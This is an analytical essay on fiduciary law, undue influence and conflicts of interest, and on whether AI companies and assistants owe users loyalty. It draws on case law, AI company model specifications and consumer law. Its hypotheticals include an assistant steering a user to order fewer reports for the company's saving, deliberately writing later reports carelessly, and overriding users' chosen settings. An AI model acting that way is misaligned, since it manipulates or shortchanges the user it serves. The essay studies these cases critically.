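These rules bind only fiduciaries. Trustees, company directors, business partners and solicitors are fiduciaries because of their roles. For everyone else, the leading English authority is now the UK Supreme Court's *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Ltd* (2025), the case of the car dealers who took commission from lenders. The Court of Appeal had decided in the customers' favor, but the Supreme Court disagreed. Under its test, an adviser must have assumed responsibility for another person's property or affairs in circumstances where he knows, or ought to realize, that she can expect him to put his own interests aside. He need not say so expressly or have heard of fiduciary duties.

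The court held that the dealers did not become fiduciaries merely because the customers trusted them or depended on them to arrange the loan, the two features the customers' lawyers had relied on. People also trust plumbers to do a job properly, but plumbers are not fiduciaries. A wine waiter who recommends a bottle considers what the diner will enjoy, but he is selling wine for the restaurant. If he tells her that the cheaper bottle would suit her better, he has been helpful without promising to disregard the restaurant's interests. An offer to find someone the best deal is not a promise to act selflessly either. An AI company's assurances to its users would presumably face the same test.

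In *UK Supreme Court on Fiduciaries (Again)*, a message to an academic mailing list, Clover Alcolea (2025) read the judgment as moving English law back towards analogies with the established categories. That makes the law more predictable for businesses, but it also means that someone who relies heavily on an adviser may have no claim to the adviser's loyalty, because the adviser never offered it.

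A solicitor's fiduciary duty also covers only the work his client has hired him to do. If the employee's solicitor tells her at a party that she doesn't need a bigger garden, he speaks as an acquaintance, even if he lives next door and would rather she didn't buy the adjoining plot.

Even when an adviser owes the customer no loyalty, the law may still require fairness. One of the customers, Marcus Johnson, won his case under the Consumer Credit Act 1974, which lets a court reopen a loan if the relationship between lender and borrower is unfair. The UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Limited* (2025) reports that the lender had paid the dealer a commission equal to 25 per cent of the sum Johnson borrowed, or 55 per cent of the total charge for his credit. According to his documents, the dealer chose from a panel of lenders to suit his needs, but this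 lender had the right of first refusal. Johnson hadn't read the documents, but the court doubted that a lender could expect an unsophisticated customer to do so, particularly as nothing drew attention to the relevant statements. It awarded him the commission with interest.

Under this statute, both the size of the stake and the false impression of impartiality mattered. The court added that hiding a commission does not always make a relationship unfair. For a fiduciary, hiding a much smaller commission would have been enough.

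### The patient who did not see a cardiologist

American courts spent years on a case in which the claimant alleged that an adviser with a stake had talked a man out of care that might have saved his life. Patrick Shea's employer, the technology company Seagate, provided his health cover through Medica, a health maintenance organization (HMO). An HMO receives a fixed sum for each patient and pays for whatever covered care the patient needs. Medica paid for specialists only when a patient's family doctor referred him.

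Dianne Shea gave this account of her husband's death. After being hospitalized for severe chest pains on a business trip abroad, he went back to his family doctor several times, still in pain, and described his family's history of heart disease. The doctor said he didn't need a cardiologist. When her husband offered to pay for one himself, the doctor persuaded him that at forty he was too young, and had too few symptoms, to justify the visit. Her husband died of heart failure a few months later. He hadn't known that Medica rewarded doctors for making few referrals and cut their fees for making many. She said that if he had known, he would have ignored the advice, paid for the cardiologist and lived.

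In *Shea v. Esensten* (1997), the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, considered her claim against Medica. A lower court had dismissed it without a trial, so the judges had to assume that her allegations were true and decide whether the law would then give her a remedy. They held that it would. Under ERISA, the federal statute on employee benefit plans, those who administer a plan are fiduciaries and must tell members about material facts that could harm their interests. A sick patient relies on his doctor's advice about specialists, so he needs to know if the insurer is paying the doctor to advise against them. The lower court had thought that Seagate's employees already realized referrals cost their doctors money, but the appeals judges replied that the employees still wouldn't have known about the bonuses and penalties.

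The ruling concerned the health plan and did not decide whether the doctors themselves had to disclose anything, or whether money had influenced them.

A Minnesota jury heard the negligence claim against the doctors in October 1999. The evidence, set out in the Minnesota Court of Appeals' *Shea v. Esensten* (2001), was much less clear than the story. Shea had passed an exercise stress test in early 1992, and a cardiologist in Thailand had examined him that June and ruled out a cardiac cause. His widow testified that he had asked to see a cardiologist at home, but the medical records contained no such request, and one of the doctors said he would have made the referral if Shea had insisted. The doctors did send him to a gastroenterologist, because they thought his stomach was the problem. A heart tracing a month before his death was normal.

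Medical experts disagreed about whether Shea should have seen a cardiologist. One who thought so said he didn't know whether the diagnosis was a fatal mistake. The jury also heard that Shea had kept smoking, had not taken all his medication, and had driven past two hospitals on his way to the clinic the day he died. It put all the fault on him rather than on the doctors.

The jury never learned about the referral incentives because the trial judge had excluded that evidence. In 2000, while the widow was appealing the exclusion in the state courts, the Eighth Circuit ruled on another part of the dispute. LSU Law's *Suing physicians for negligent misrepresentation of MCO conflicts of interest* summarizes the ruling. She claimed that the doctor's silence about the incentives amounted to a claim to her husband that the doctor had no conflict of interest. The doctors replied that she had no complaint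 left because a jury had now found their treatment adequate. The judges let her claim go ahead. A doctor who treats a patient carefully can still wrong him by misleading him about a conflict of interest.

In 2001 the Minnesota court upheld the exclusion. To prove negligence, a patient has to show that the doctor's treatment fell below the accepted standard, but not why it did. The court said that evidence about incentives can be relevant, but only if there is a "plausible link" between the incentive and the treatment. By then the widow was arguing that referrals reduced the clinic's income, and so the number of doctors it could employ. Her best evidence was the minutes of a 1988 meeting at which one of the doctors expressed concern about the contract with Medica. She had no evidence that the clinic discouraged referrals in other ways, or that the doctors had refused necessary referrals to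 other patients. The court also noted that a Minnesota statute excused doctors from telling patients about this kind of contract.

The court was right that a doctor's finances cannot make careful treatment careless. But requiring patients to prove a link between the two is harder on them than it sounds, because most of the evidence the court found missing was in the clinic's own files, and a single family knows only how the doctors treated one man. Someone who challenges the advice itself usually has to prove much more than someone who complains that the adviser hid a stake.

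### What survived of the 1997 ruling

In June 2000 the US Supreme Court limited the use of fiduciary law against HMOs. Cynthia Herdrich's doctor had found an inflamed mass in her abdomen and made her wait eight days for an ultrasound at a clinic staffed by her HMO, more than fifty miles away. Her appendix burst before the appointment. A jury awarded her $35,000 for malpractice. She also argued that the HMO had broken a fiduciary duty under ERISA, because the doctors who owned it shared the money they saved by limiting care.

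The US Supreme Court's *Pegram v. Herdrich* (2000) unanimously rejected the second claim. The court held that an HMO does not act as a fiduciary under ERISA when its doctors make decisions like the one about the ultrasound, which mix medical judgment about what a patient needs with a ruling on what her plan will cover. Justice Souter explained that every HMO has to give doctors some reason to ration care, whereas doctors who charge for each service have an incentive to provide too much. If a financial reason to do less were itself disloyal, no for-profit HMO could lawfully exist, although Congress had promoted HMOs for 27 years. A narrower rule, against withholding care solely for money, would not have helped patients much either, because the HMO would reply that its doctor had good medical reasons and the court would then be trying an ordinary malpractice case.

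Pegram left the 1997 Shea ruling standing, because Herdrich was no longer complaining about disclosure by the time her case reached the Supreme Court. In a footnote, Souter accepted that HMOs could arguably have a duty, when administering a plan, to disclose facts affecting members' material interests, but the court did not decide the point. Other federal appeals courts have been more cautious than the Eighth Circuit. In Ehlmann v Kaiser (2000), the Fifth Circuit refused to read a general duty to disclose doctors' pay into ERISA. In Horvath v Keystone (2003), the Third Circuit found no such duty where the member had not asked and the HMO had no reason to think its silence would harm her. The Shea ruling is therefore safest on facts like those the widow alleged, where a patient with worrying symptoms needs a referral that his plan covers and doesn't know that the plan pays his doctor to withhold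 it.

### A vow of poverty

Religious orders have long advised their members to want less. In 1871 Miss Allcard became a full member of an Anglican sisterhood that worked among the poor, and took vows of poverty, chastity and obedience. The rules required the sisters to regard the superior's voice as the voice of God, and forbade them to seek outside advice without her permission. The vow of poverty required each sister to give up her property, but she could give it to relatives or the poor instead of the sisterhood. Over the next few years Miss Allcard transferred about £7,000 in money and railway stock to the superior, Miss Skinner.

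Miss Allcard left in 1879, became a Roman Catholic, and about six years later sued to recover what remained. In Allcard v Skinner (1887), the Court of Appeal found that Miss Skinner had put no pressure on her beyond what followed from the vows and the rules, and that Miss Allcard had joined willingly and knew what she was giving. The judges still held that the law presumed undue influence.

A claimant can prove undue influence directly, by showing that someone bullied or tricked her into a gift. Where she can't, a court will presume it if she trusted the recipient or was under the recipient's influence, and the gift is too large to explain by friendship, charity or other ordinary motives. A sister's gift of a fortune to her superior would raise suspicion in a way that a Christmas present would not. The recipient then has to show that the giver acted of her own free will, usually by showing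 that she had independent advice. Miss Skinner could not show this, because the rules of her own house made it hard for sisters to get such advice.

Miss Allcard still lost. Two of the three judges held that she had waited too long. After leaving, she was free of the superior's influence, knew what she had given and had access to a lawyer, yet for years she chose not to ask for it back. In their view, this confirmed the gift. The third judge, Lord Justice Cotton, would have let her recover the railway stock, worth about £1,700, that the superior still held. None of the judges would have made the superior repay what the sisterhood had already spent, with Miss Allcard's agreement, on its charitable work.

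Undue influence could be presumed without proof of greed, so the presumption could apply to Miss Skinner even if she gained nothing personally. She lived under the same vows and spent the money on the poor, which makes her look more like Seneca's cloakless Demetrius than like a landlord saving the price of a kitchen. But Cotton explained that in cases of presumed influence the court intervenes on grounds of public policy, to prevent abuse of such relationships, and need not find that the recipient did anything wrong. The sisterhood also had a stake, even if its superior did not, and people will often press harder for a cause they believe in than for themselves, and feel less ashamed of it. The judges did take Miss Skinner's selflessness into account when they considered which money she might have to return.

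Trust and dependence matter much more here than in Hopcraft, where they could not make the car dealers fiduciaries. But undue influence protects people only against transactions. If Miss Skinner had persuaded Miss Allcard to want less but received nothing from her, there would have been no gift to undo. Similarly, if a landlord convinces his tenant that she is happy with her old kitchen, he saves the cost of a new one, but she has signed nothing and given him nothing. If he persuades her to sign away a right to have the kitchen replaced, a court could set that agreement aside, provided she could show that he had the necessary influence over her.

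### Prevention, proof and the honest adviser

Judges and scholars have defended the strict fiduciary rules in three ways, each of which supports a somewhat different version of the rules. The most common defense is that they prevent conflicts of interest. In Rukhadze, Lord Briggs spoke of "human frailty in the face of temptation" and argued that fiduciaries will avoid conflicts if they know they can never keep the proceeds.

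Simple arithmetic partly supports him. Suppose a trustee can make £10,000 by disloyalty, and half of such schemes are discovered. If he must hand over the whole profit whenever he is caught, the scheme is still worth £5,000 to him on average, before legal costs. If half of those caught could persuade a court that they would have made the money anyway, it would be worth £7,500. Allowing that defense would increase the temptation, but the current rule does not remove it. That would take a penalty larger than the profit, and Lord Leggatt denied that equity should punish people in that way.

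The defense based on difficulty of proof is that outsiders can't discover how a stake affected someone's judgment, and that the person who knows best has every reason to shade the truth. This fits Keech well, since nobody could have shown how hard the trustee had argued with the landlord. It fits Boardman less well, because Fox testified that he would never have let the trust buy the shares, and the defendants still lost.

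Boardman makes more sense if the rule follows from what loyalty is. Lord Briggs took this view: a fiduciary acts for someone else, so any profit from his position belongs to that person from the moment he makes it. The rule then doesn't depend on temptation or missing evidence. A man who collects rent for a friend has to hand it over even if he was never tempted to keep it. But if the whole profit in Rukhadze belonged to the business, it is hard to see why the men who took it in bad faith should keep a quarter as an allowance. *Accounting for Profits* similarly finds the basis of the allowance obscure.

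Gareth Jones in 1968 and John Langbein in 2005 argued that the rule catches advisers whom it should encourage. Lord Leggatt took their criticism seriously. He struggled to justify taking the profit from a fiduciary who acted honestly and in his principal's interests, brought her a profit she could not otherwise have had, and could do so only by also investing his own money. He said that a challenge on those facts would have deserved serious consideration, but the defendants in Rukhadze could not make it because they met none of these conditions.

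The usual reply is that an honest adviser can ask for consent. The employee's solicitor can do this easily. If he thinks she should let the raise go and would gain a few dollars if she did, he can tell her the amount and let her decide whether she still wants his opinion. Boardman would have found it much harder, because one of his trustees was senile, the beneficiaries included a dead son's family, and the opportunity might have passed while he explained it to them all. A more timid solicitor would have left the shares alone, and the trust would have been £47,000 poorer.

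## Deciding what AI companies and their systems owe

As of 2026, a company that sells an AI assistant has no general legal duty of loyalty to its users. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, points out that if a user's interests conflict with an advertiser's, the assistant could favor the advertiser without telling her. He and several other scholars want these companies to owe users duties like those a solicitor owes a client. They argue that the user relies on the assistant for advice but can't see how the company built it or why it answers as it does, and that the company can change it at any time.

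### From personal data to personal advice

The proposal began as a way to protect personal data. Balkin (2015), an American law professor, called doctors and lawyers "information fiduciaries" because they take on special duties about what they learn from clients. These professionals encourage trust from clients who can't easily monitor them. Balkin argued that many online companies are in the same position, because they keep their operations secret and invite users to confide in them. He thought their duties might be narrower than a doctor's. He argued that American governments could enforce such duties without violating the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

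A duty about information covers little advice. It would stop the company from exploiting what the woman had told it about her worries, but the company's assistant could say "You would be happier wanting two" without knowing anything about her. Richards and Hartzog's *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) comes closer to addressing such advice, because it considers a duty that would cover people's online experiences as well as their data, and it is aimed at companies that exploit those who trust them.

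The best-known objection comes from the American legal scholars Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*. Their main example was Facebook. In *Symposium*, their short summary of the argument, they point out that the directors of such a company already owe fiduciary duties to its shareholders, and that what is good for users will often be bad for shareholders. Suppose honest advice would lead a million flat-fee subscribers to run five more tasks each a month, and each task costs the company $2. The advice would then cost the company $10 million a month. A director loyal to the shareholders would question that expense, even if a director loyal to the subscribers would accept it.

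Khan and Pozen also thought the comparison between Facebook and a doctor or lawyer was weak. Facebook gives people access to a network rather than individual professional judgment. Its only paying customers are advertisers, so it has little economic reason to put users first. Surveys suggested that over two-thirds of its users didn't know it collected data to classify their interests, which makes it hard to say they had consented to the arrangement. Finally, Khan and Pozen feared that a weak duty of loyalty would replace stronger measures against the company's business model and its dominance of the market.

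In *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021), Tuch replies that the objection about shareholders misreads corporate law. Directors have to run a company within the law, so if a statute required loyalty to users, corporate law would require directors to comply, even at the shareholders' expense. Large financial firms can already owe duties to both customers and shareholders. BlackRock managed $8.68 trillion for its customers at the end of 2020 and often acts as their fiduciary, while its directors owe loyalty to its shareholders. As for the companies' self-interest, Tuch answers that the temptation to exploit someone is often the reason for imposing a fiduciary duty. He concedes that a strict version of the duty might force digital companies to change how they make money, and that its supporters need to say more exactly what it would require.

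Tuch has the stronger argument about shareholders, but only once the duty exists. Until a court or legislature creates it, a director who gives up $10 million a month for users' sake has to defend the decision as good business. Courts seemed unlikely to create the duty on their own. In the same online symposium, LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation, Not Common Law Duties* noted that no court had yet recognized an information fiduciary at common law, and recommended Balkin's idea as a model for legislation.

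The woman using an AI assistant is in some respects more like a lawyer's client than a Facebook user is. The assistant gives her individual advice, often needs personal information to do so, and charges her for the service. Consent is still a problem, because few subscribers know what a task costs the company, and those who don't know can't consent to its financial interest in their using less.

### Two proposals for AI assistants

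Lange's *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) gives the more detailed account. It starts with the company's control over things central to users' welfare, such as their time, attention and mental health. Users can't protect themselves from the company's choices, because they have no access to the training data or the company's own tests. They also come to rely on the assistant over weeks and months, as they tell it more about themselves and adapt it to their work.

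Lange recognizes that these facts alone don't create a fiduciary duty. Employers have a good deal of control over their employees' welfare without being their fiduciaries. The company must also have undertaken to act in the user's interests, and Lange thinks it does this through the assistant's design. An assistant built to give advice expresses attention and concern, and so invites the user to rely on it. He judges the strength of the undertaking by what the assistant is for, how much it encourages users to disclose, and how long the company expects them to keep using it. In his view, even a general-purpose assistant can meet this standard after months of personal use.

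An English court would probably require more than a considerate manner. Under the test in Hopcraft, a research assistant with a pleasant tone may offer no more than the wine waiter does. One that a company markets as a confidant with no interests of its own would be harder to compare to a waiter. In any case, Lange addresses how companies should organize themselves and doesn't offer individual users a legal remedy.

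He derives four duties, which would apply to the woman's assistant roughly as follows.

| Duty | What Lange asks of the company | What it would mean for the woman |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Control the assistant in users' interests and don't subordinate them to its own | The $20 saving must not influence how it trains or instructs the assistant |
| Care | Make competent decisions, and look for harms that users can't see for themselves | It checks whether people who took the advice later missed what they gave up |
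| Candor | Disclose material facts at the start and when they change | It tells her that it saves money if she runs fewer tasks |
| Good faith | Revise the assistant only for purposes consistent with the relationship | It doesn't turn her research tool into a coach in moderation |

Lange adopts the older law's strict view of loyalty, writing that a conflict of interest breaches it whether or not it does harm. If any financial stake were a breach, no company could sell an assistant, since flat fees and charges per use both create one. The US Supreme Court made a similar point about HMOs. But Lange also allows companies to make a profit, and says the breach lies in the "conflicted basis" of a decision. The more workable reading is that the company may save money when a user runs fewer tasks, but may not let the saving guide its decisions about what the assistant tells her.

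Lange asks companies to eliminate a conflict if they can. If they can't, they must neutralize it by keeping it from affecting their judgment, and if that fails, they must stop the activity. To neutralize a conflict, a company might separate the staff responsible for usage figures from those who design the assistant, have outsiders review its training, record the reasons for each decision, and make an identifiable person responsible. Lange doubts that these measures are enough where a company trains its assistant on the same engagement measures that bring in revenue. The money a flat-fee provider saves when people use its assistant less may be easier to isolate. If the company leaves computing costs out of both the training reward and the assistant's instructions, that saving has fewer ways to affect the advice.

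Erickson's proposal is shorter and relies more on disclosure. He bases the duty on human-like design, which leads users to see an assistant as an attentive and competent adviser. A company that designs an assistant this way should have it serve the user's best interests, protect her privacy and deal openly with conflicts. If a user asks about small-business loans on a platform funded by payday lenders, the assistant should tell her about the funding. If she asks Grok about its owner, Elon Musk, it could remind her that it is unlikely to be neutral. Erickson's test is whether a reasonable person would think the assistant compromised by its ownership, finances or politics. If a conflict is serious enough, the assistant may decline to answer and explain why.

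By that test, the woman's assistant should probably have mentioned the company's saving. Erickson doesn't say how large a stake has to be before it needs a warning, and users would soon learn to skip the warnings if an assistant reported every stake of a few cents.

Both writers assume that the company gains when people use its assistant more. Lange wants to keep the pursuit of engagement from influencing design decisions, and Erickson says that a fiduciary assistant would not seek engagement that harms users' mental wellbeing. A flat-fee provider could satisfy both demands, and save money, by telling its customers to use the assistant less. To cover the woman's case, a duty of loyalty must also apply when the company gains from lower use.

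### Who would owe the duty

Erickson considers the objection that an AI assistant is a tool, and that nobody expects loyalty from a hammer or a stove. He answers that an assistant gives guidance across much of a person's life. In any case, he adds, the law could place a duty of loyalty on the companies that design and deploy it.

Fiduciary law would have trouble placing the duty of loyalty on an AI system instead of the company behind it. The usual remedy is to make the disloyal adviser hand over the profit, but an AI system owns nothing and isn't a legal person, so no one can sue it or recover money from it. A guide dog can be loyal in the everyday sense, but if its trainer had taught it to stop at a café that paid him, the dog's owner would complain about the trainer.

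It still makes sense to ask whether a system behaves loyally. A loyal assistant's advice would depend on facts about the woman, such as what she needs the reports for, and would not shift with the company's costs. An assistant could fail at this even without information about those costs, because training might have given it a habit of persuading people to want less. Good behavior by the assistant also doesn't show that the company is loyal. Lange points out that a company can correct what its system says and still make every later decision about the system under the same conflict of interest.

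Often more than one company is involved. Suppose the woman uses the small firm's app, and the firm has instructed the model to encourage customers to be content with less. Under Lange's account, duties fall on whoever has control and are shared where control is shared. The firm would answer for its instruction, and the AI company for how it trained the model and perhaps for letting firms use it this way. Lange leaves open what happens when people download a model and run it themselves. He also sets aside assistants that people have to use, for instance because their employer requires it, although the employer may then have the largest stake.

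### What she wants and what is good for her

A duty of loyalty to the woman could mean loyalty to her wants or to her interests. An assistant loyal to her wants would write the twelve reports she asked for as well as it could, without trying to talk her out of them. But one loyal to her interests might have to speak up if it saw that she opened only two and spent her evenings worrying about the rest. Good solicitors do the same when they advise a client against a lawsuit she is eager to bring, and most clients would be angry to learn that their solicitor had kept quiet.

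Loyalty to her interests is also convenient for a flat-fee provider, which can claim to be serving her long-term good while saving $2 on every report she gives up. Its staff may sincerely believe the claim, and she will find it hard to disprove. If she insists that she wants twelve, the company can treat her insistence as a symptom of the problem. If she gives in and later says she is satisfied with two, the company can say this proves it right, although people often get used to having less whether or not the change was good for them.

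In a similar case that Lange discusses, a developer decides that users would be better off with an assistant that resists their requests more often. It expects engagement to fall but makes the change anyway, after announcing it and explaining why. The new version overrides settings that some users had chosen. Lange says the developer was loyal, because it acted against its commercial interest, and candid, because it told everyone. He still thinks it acted wrongly, because users never authorized it to impose its own idea of what was good for them, even if that idea was correct. His duty of good faith is meant to cover such cases, and it gives users an objection that doesn't depend on showing a commercial motive.

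In Lange's example, whether the announcement is evidence of the developer's loyalty depends on how it charges customers. If they pay a flat fee, a fall in use saves it money, so the same announcement wouldn't show whether the developer is loyal.

His duty of good faith also has a gap. It applies only to changes made after people have started using an assistant, because he thinks users accept the assistant as they find it. A company that designed its assistant from the start to recommend moderation would not break this duty, though it might break the duty of loyalty if it chose the design to save money.

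Erickson also worries about autonomy. He doesn't think a duty to serve someone's best interests should turn the assistant into a moral authority. Someone who asks which vape to buy might get a warning about the risks, but should still be able to get the information. He would decide when an assistant should go further and refuse by considering how severe and how likely the harm is, whether it is sudden or gradual, and whether it falls on other people. Wanting too many research reports is a mild problem that mainly affects the woman herself, so by these standards the assistant has little reason to do more than comment.

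That suggests a practical compromise in which the assistant bases its advice on her interests but does the work she wants. It may tell her once, with its reasons, that two reports might be enough, and then write all twelve as well as it can. The company then saves nothing unless she agrees to fewer. If it instead wrote the last ten carelessly so that she would stop asking for them, it would be disloyal to both her wants and her interests.

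What she asked for matters too. She had complained that she was never satisfied, which invites an adviser to comment on what she wants. The same remark would have been an intrusion if she had only typed in the subject of her third report. She may also have chosen a setting that forbids such remarks, and an assistant that ignores it can't easily claim to be acting on her behalf.

The compromise doesn't remove the company's stake, and a persuasive assistant could still win her agreement with bad reasons. Someone has to judge whether her wish for twelve is a considered preference or a mistake she can't see. Lange notes that the developer makes this judgment, and suggests that people with no commercial interest in the answer should be able to review it.

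### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. In these documents, neither company promises to act as a fiduciary, but both address their own interests.

The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) forbids the company's models to adopt or pursue goals beyond those that follow from their instructions. The forbidden goals include "revenue or upsell" for OpenAI and accumulating computing resources for the model itself. OpenAI places this rule among its highest, which neither users nor the businesses that build on its models can override. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the updates to the spec announced in December 2025 and August 2026 mostly concerned other matters, such as conversations with teenagers.

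OpenAI illustrates the rule with a user on the free plan who is short of money and wonders whether to upgrade. In the approved answer, the model compares the plans and says the free one may still serve him well. This is the easy case, because the advice to want less goes against OpenAI's financial interest. OpenAI gives no matching example in which it would save money by discouraging a subscriber. The rule's wording is broad enough to cover that case, because the list of forbidden goals is open-ended and saving OpenAI money would be another goal that nobody had given the model.

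In its comment on the example, OpenAI says that because of the potential conflict of interest, the assistant should steer people towards paid plans only where this clearly fits their stated goals and circumstances. A similar rule for the woman would let the assistant steer her towards fewer tasks only where that clearly fits her stated goals and circumstances. Telling her "You would be happier wanting two," with no reasons given, would break that rule.

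The rule protects users less well from other businesses. OpenAI gives developers, the businesses that build products on its models, broad latitude to instruct those models, and it ranks developers' instructions above users'. One of its examples is a shop's assistant that steers customers towards the shop's own products. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not see these instructions and may have different goals from the developer. The small app firm could therefore try to have the model encourage moderation to reduce the firm's own costs. The main obstacle is OpenAI's separate commitment not to allow anyone to use its models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy, which raises the question of whether mild encouragement is manipulation.

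When discussing users' long-term good, OpenAI compares the assistant to a conscientious employee. The assistant may politely push back when a request seems to go against what it can reasonably infer to be the user's best interests, but it should respect her final decision. This is close to advising her according to her interests while acting on what she wants.

Anthropic released its own document, *Claude's Constitution*, in January 2026. The company uses it directly in training, including to rank possible responses, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026). In it, Anthropic tells Claude to give the company's interests no special weight when informing or advising people, except for legal, financial and reputational harm that Claude's own behavior might cause the company. This exception most naturally covers things like lawsuits, not the $2 cost of an ordinary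 task, but Anthropic could have said so more plainly. Anthropic also tells Claude not to exploit people's psychological weaknesses, and to treat any influence it would be uncomfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. The woman's assistant would have trouble passing that second test if it had left out the company's saving because mentioning it might have led her to ignore the advice.

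Anthropic puts more emphasis on users' long-term good. Dataconomy quotes its instruction that Claude consider "the long-term flourishing of the user and not just their immediate interests." That gives Claude more room to tell a user that she wants too much, but it also makes it easier for a company that gains from her restraint to claim the advice is for her own good. Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, though it accepts that firm commitments are better where flexibility would create incentives for manipulation. Advice to want less seems a good candidate for such a commitment when Anthropic gains from it.

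In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany asks how Claude's loyalty to Anthropic, the company that made it, might affect its answers to researchers who are critical of the company or to users comparing Claude with its competitors. A similar doubt arises when a user asks Claude whether she needs more of it.

These documents state how companies intend their models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the company's models don't yet fully follow the Spec, partly because training can accidentally teach them something else. It also says that the Spec describes the model and not the whole product. A rule about what ChatGPT says therefore doesn't govern OpenAI's prices or usage limits, which largely determine the company's stake in ChatGPT's advice.

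### What the law already forbids

The European Union has the law most directly concerned with manipulation by AI. Since February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has banned systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It covers a system that has this effect even if nobody intended it. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

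The invented case almost certainly falls outside this ban. One plain sentence of advice is not a subliminal technique, and it would be hard to show that the advice impaired the woman's ability to decide. The harm is probably also too small, unless she broke an important contract because she stopped ordering reports. The ban would be more likely to cover a system that played on her anxieties for months until she gave up her business. Article 5 separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities that come from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, but nothing in the woman's story suggests she has one.

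An older European law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, may suit her case better. It protects consumers from businesses that mislead them, even if the harm isn't significant. It applies after a sale as well as before, and it covers a consumer's decision not to use a right she has under a contract. Someone who has paid for unlimited tasks and is talked into running two has arguably made such a decision. Under the directive, a business can also mislead by failing to reveal a commercial purpose that isn't apparent from the context, if the omission is likely to change what an average consumer decides.

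In the United States, the main federal rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. The Commission has long accepted that a small injury to many people can be substantial. But the woman could avoid the injury by ignoring the remark and ordering her twelve reports, so a charge of unfairness would probably fail.

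Deception is more promising, because it depends on what the company has told its customers. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Fortune's *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT* (2026) quoted OpenAI's assurance that answers "are optimized based on what's most helpful to you." If the woman's provider had made the same promise while rewarding its assistant for reducing the computing she used, the Commission could act on the false promise without first deciding whether the company was a fiduciary. She couldn't sue under the federal statute herself, but many states' consumer laws allow private claims.

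Under both the European directive and the American rule on deception, much would depend on the company's records. If the company had trained or instructed the assistant with the saving in mind, it would have had a commercial purpose to disclose and perhaps a promise it could be held to. If the remark was an accident of training that saved the company $20, her claim would be much weaker, even though she heard the same words.

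## Deciding how far to discount the advice

The woman still has to decide how far to believe the remark, whatever the company has promised or the law forbids. A defender of the assistant could tell her that the company's $20 is irrelevant because it can't make the remark false. Logic textbooks seem to support him. They usually class an ad hominem argument, which attacks a person to discredit what the person says, as a fallacy, even when the attack is only that the speaker has something to gain.

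### When the stake is a fair objection

Krabbe and Walton (1993), in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, call an accusation of self-interest the bias type of ad hominem argument. In their example, Wilma tells Bob that reports of acid rain are greatly exaggerated and that dealing with it would cost too much. Bob points out that she is on the board of a coal company. Krabbe and Walton think his remark is a useful contribution, especially if she hadn't disclosed her position, but they warn that people easily mistake such a remark for a decisive refutation. Bob has given a reason not to take Wilma's argument at face value, but no evidence about acid rain itself.

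How much an adviser's stake matters depends on whether the listener is relying on her word or on her reasons. Aikin (2025), in *Three Puzzles with Ad Hominem Arguments*, distinguishes testimony from argument. When an adviser only asserts something, the listener has to take her word for it, so her competence, sincerity and fairness all bear on whether to accept it. If she gives an argument, he can examine the reasons himself, and the validity of a syllogism doesn't depend on who states it. Aikin holds that a conflict of interest makes a claim less credible without making it false, and that the listener should look for confirmation elsewhere.

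"You would be happier wanting two" rests only on the assistant's word, so the company's saving is a reason to trust it less. If the assistant had instead pointed to the reports the woman never opened, replying "You only say that because it saves you money" would have been a fallacy, because the company's motive doesn't show that she opened them.

Listeners can rarely check every part of an everyday argument. Aikin gives the example of young adults carrying book bags on a campus, who are probably students unless they are also wearing visitors' badges. Anyone who hears only about the bags has to trust the speaker not to have left out the badges. If the assistant told the woman that most users who cut down were glad they did, she couldn't know which users it had left out. Her suspicion would again be reasonable, but only about the part she can't check.

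Walton (2010), in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, lists questions to ask about a personal attack. He wrote them for attacks on character or consistency, but two apply equally well when the speaker has a stake in the outcome. The first is whether the speaker's argument depends on the speaker's credibility. The second is whether the critic concludes that the speaker's word deserves less weight, or that the claim is false. Walton illustrates the second with a parent who smokes and tells her child not to. The child may fairly question her sincerity, but he would be wrong to dismiss her evidence about diseased lungs because she smokes.

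Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, doubts that people treat bias as proof that a position is wrong often enough for the mistake to deserve a name. He asked a climate researcher why he had told an audience that people with much to lose were backing most criticism of climate predictions. The researcher answered that the critics were not motivated by a scientific interest in the truth. Hitchcock suggested that he had meant to warn the audience to examine the critics' arguments carefully, and the researcher agreed. The example gives Hitchcock less support than he needs, because he suggested the milder reading himself. But he accepts that treating bias as proof would be a mistake, so his disagreement with the textbooks makes little difference to the woman.

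She has more reason to worry about her own partiality. Aikin warns that people tend to find personal criticism relevant when it hurts someone they disagree with and irrelevant when it hurts their own side. Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that biases can make such an attack seem effective even to people who recognize it is irrelevant. A woman who badly wants her twelve reports will probably count the company's saving against the advice more heavily than one who already suspects she orders too many.

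An adviser with a stake also needs a way to answer the accusation. Krabbe and Walton point out that Wilma, who works for a coal company, is open to attack whichever side she takes. If she called acid rain a serious problem, people would ask why she worked there. A landlord has the same trouble. If he says the old kitchen is good enough, he is saving money, and if he says it isn't, his tenant will ask why he hasn't replaced it. Krabbe and Walton conclude that the accusation shifts a burden onto the speaker, who must be allowed to meet it. Wilma might cite an independent investigation that reached the same conclusion, and the landlord could bring in a surveyor the tenant chose.

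### Working out the discount

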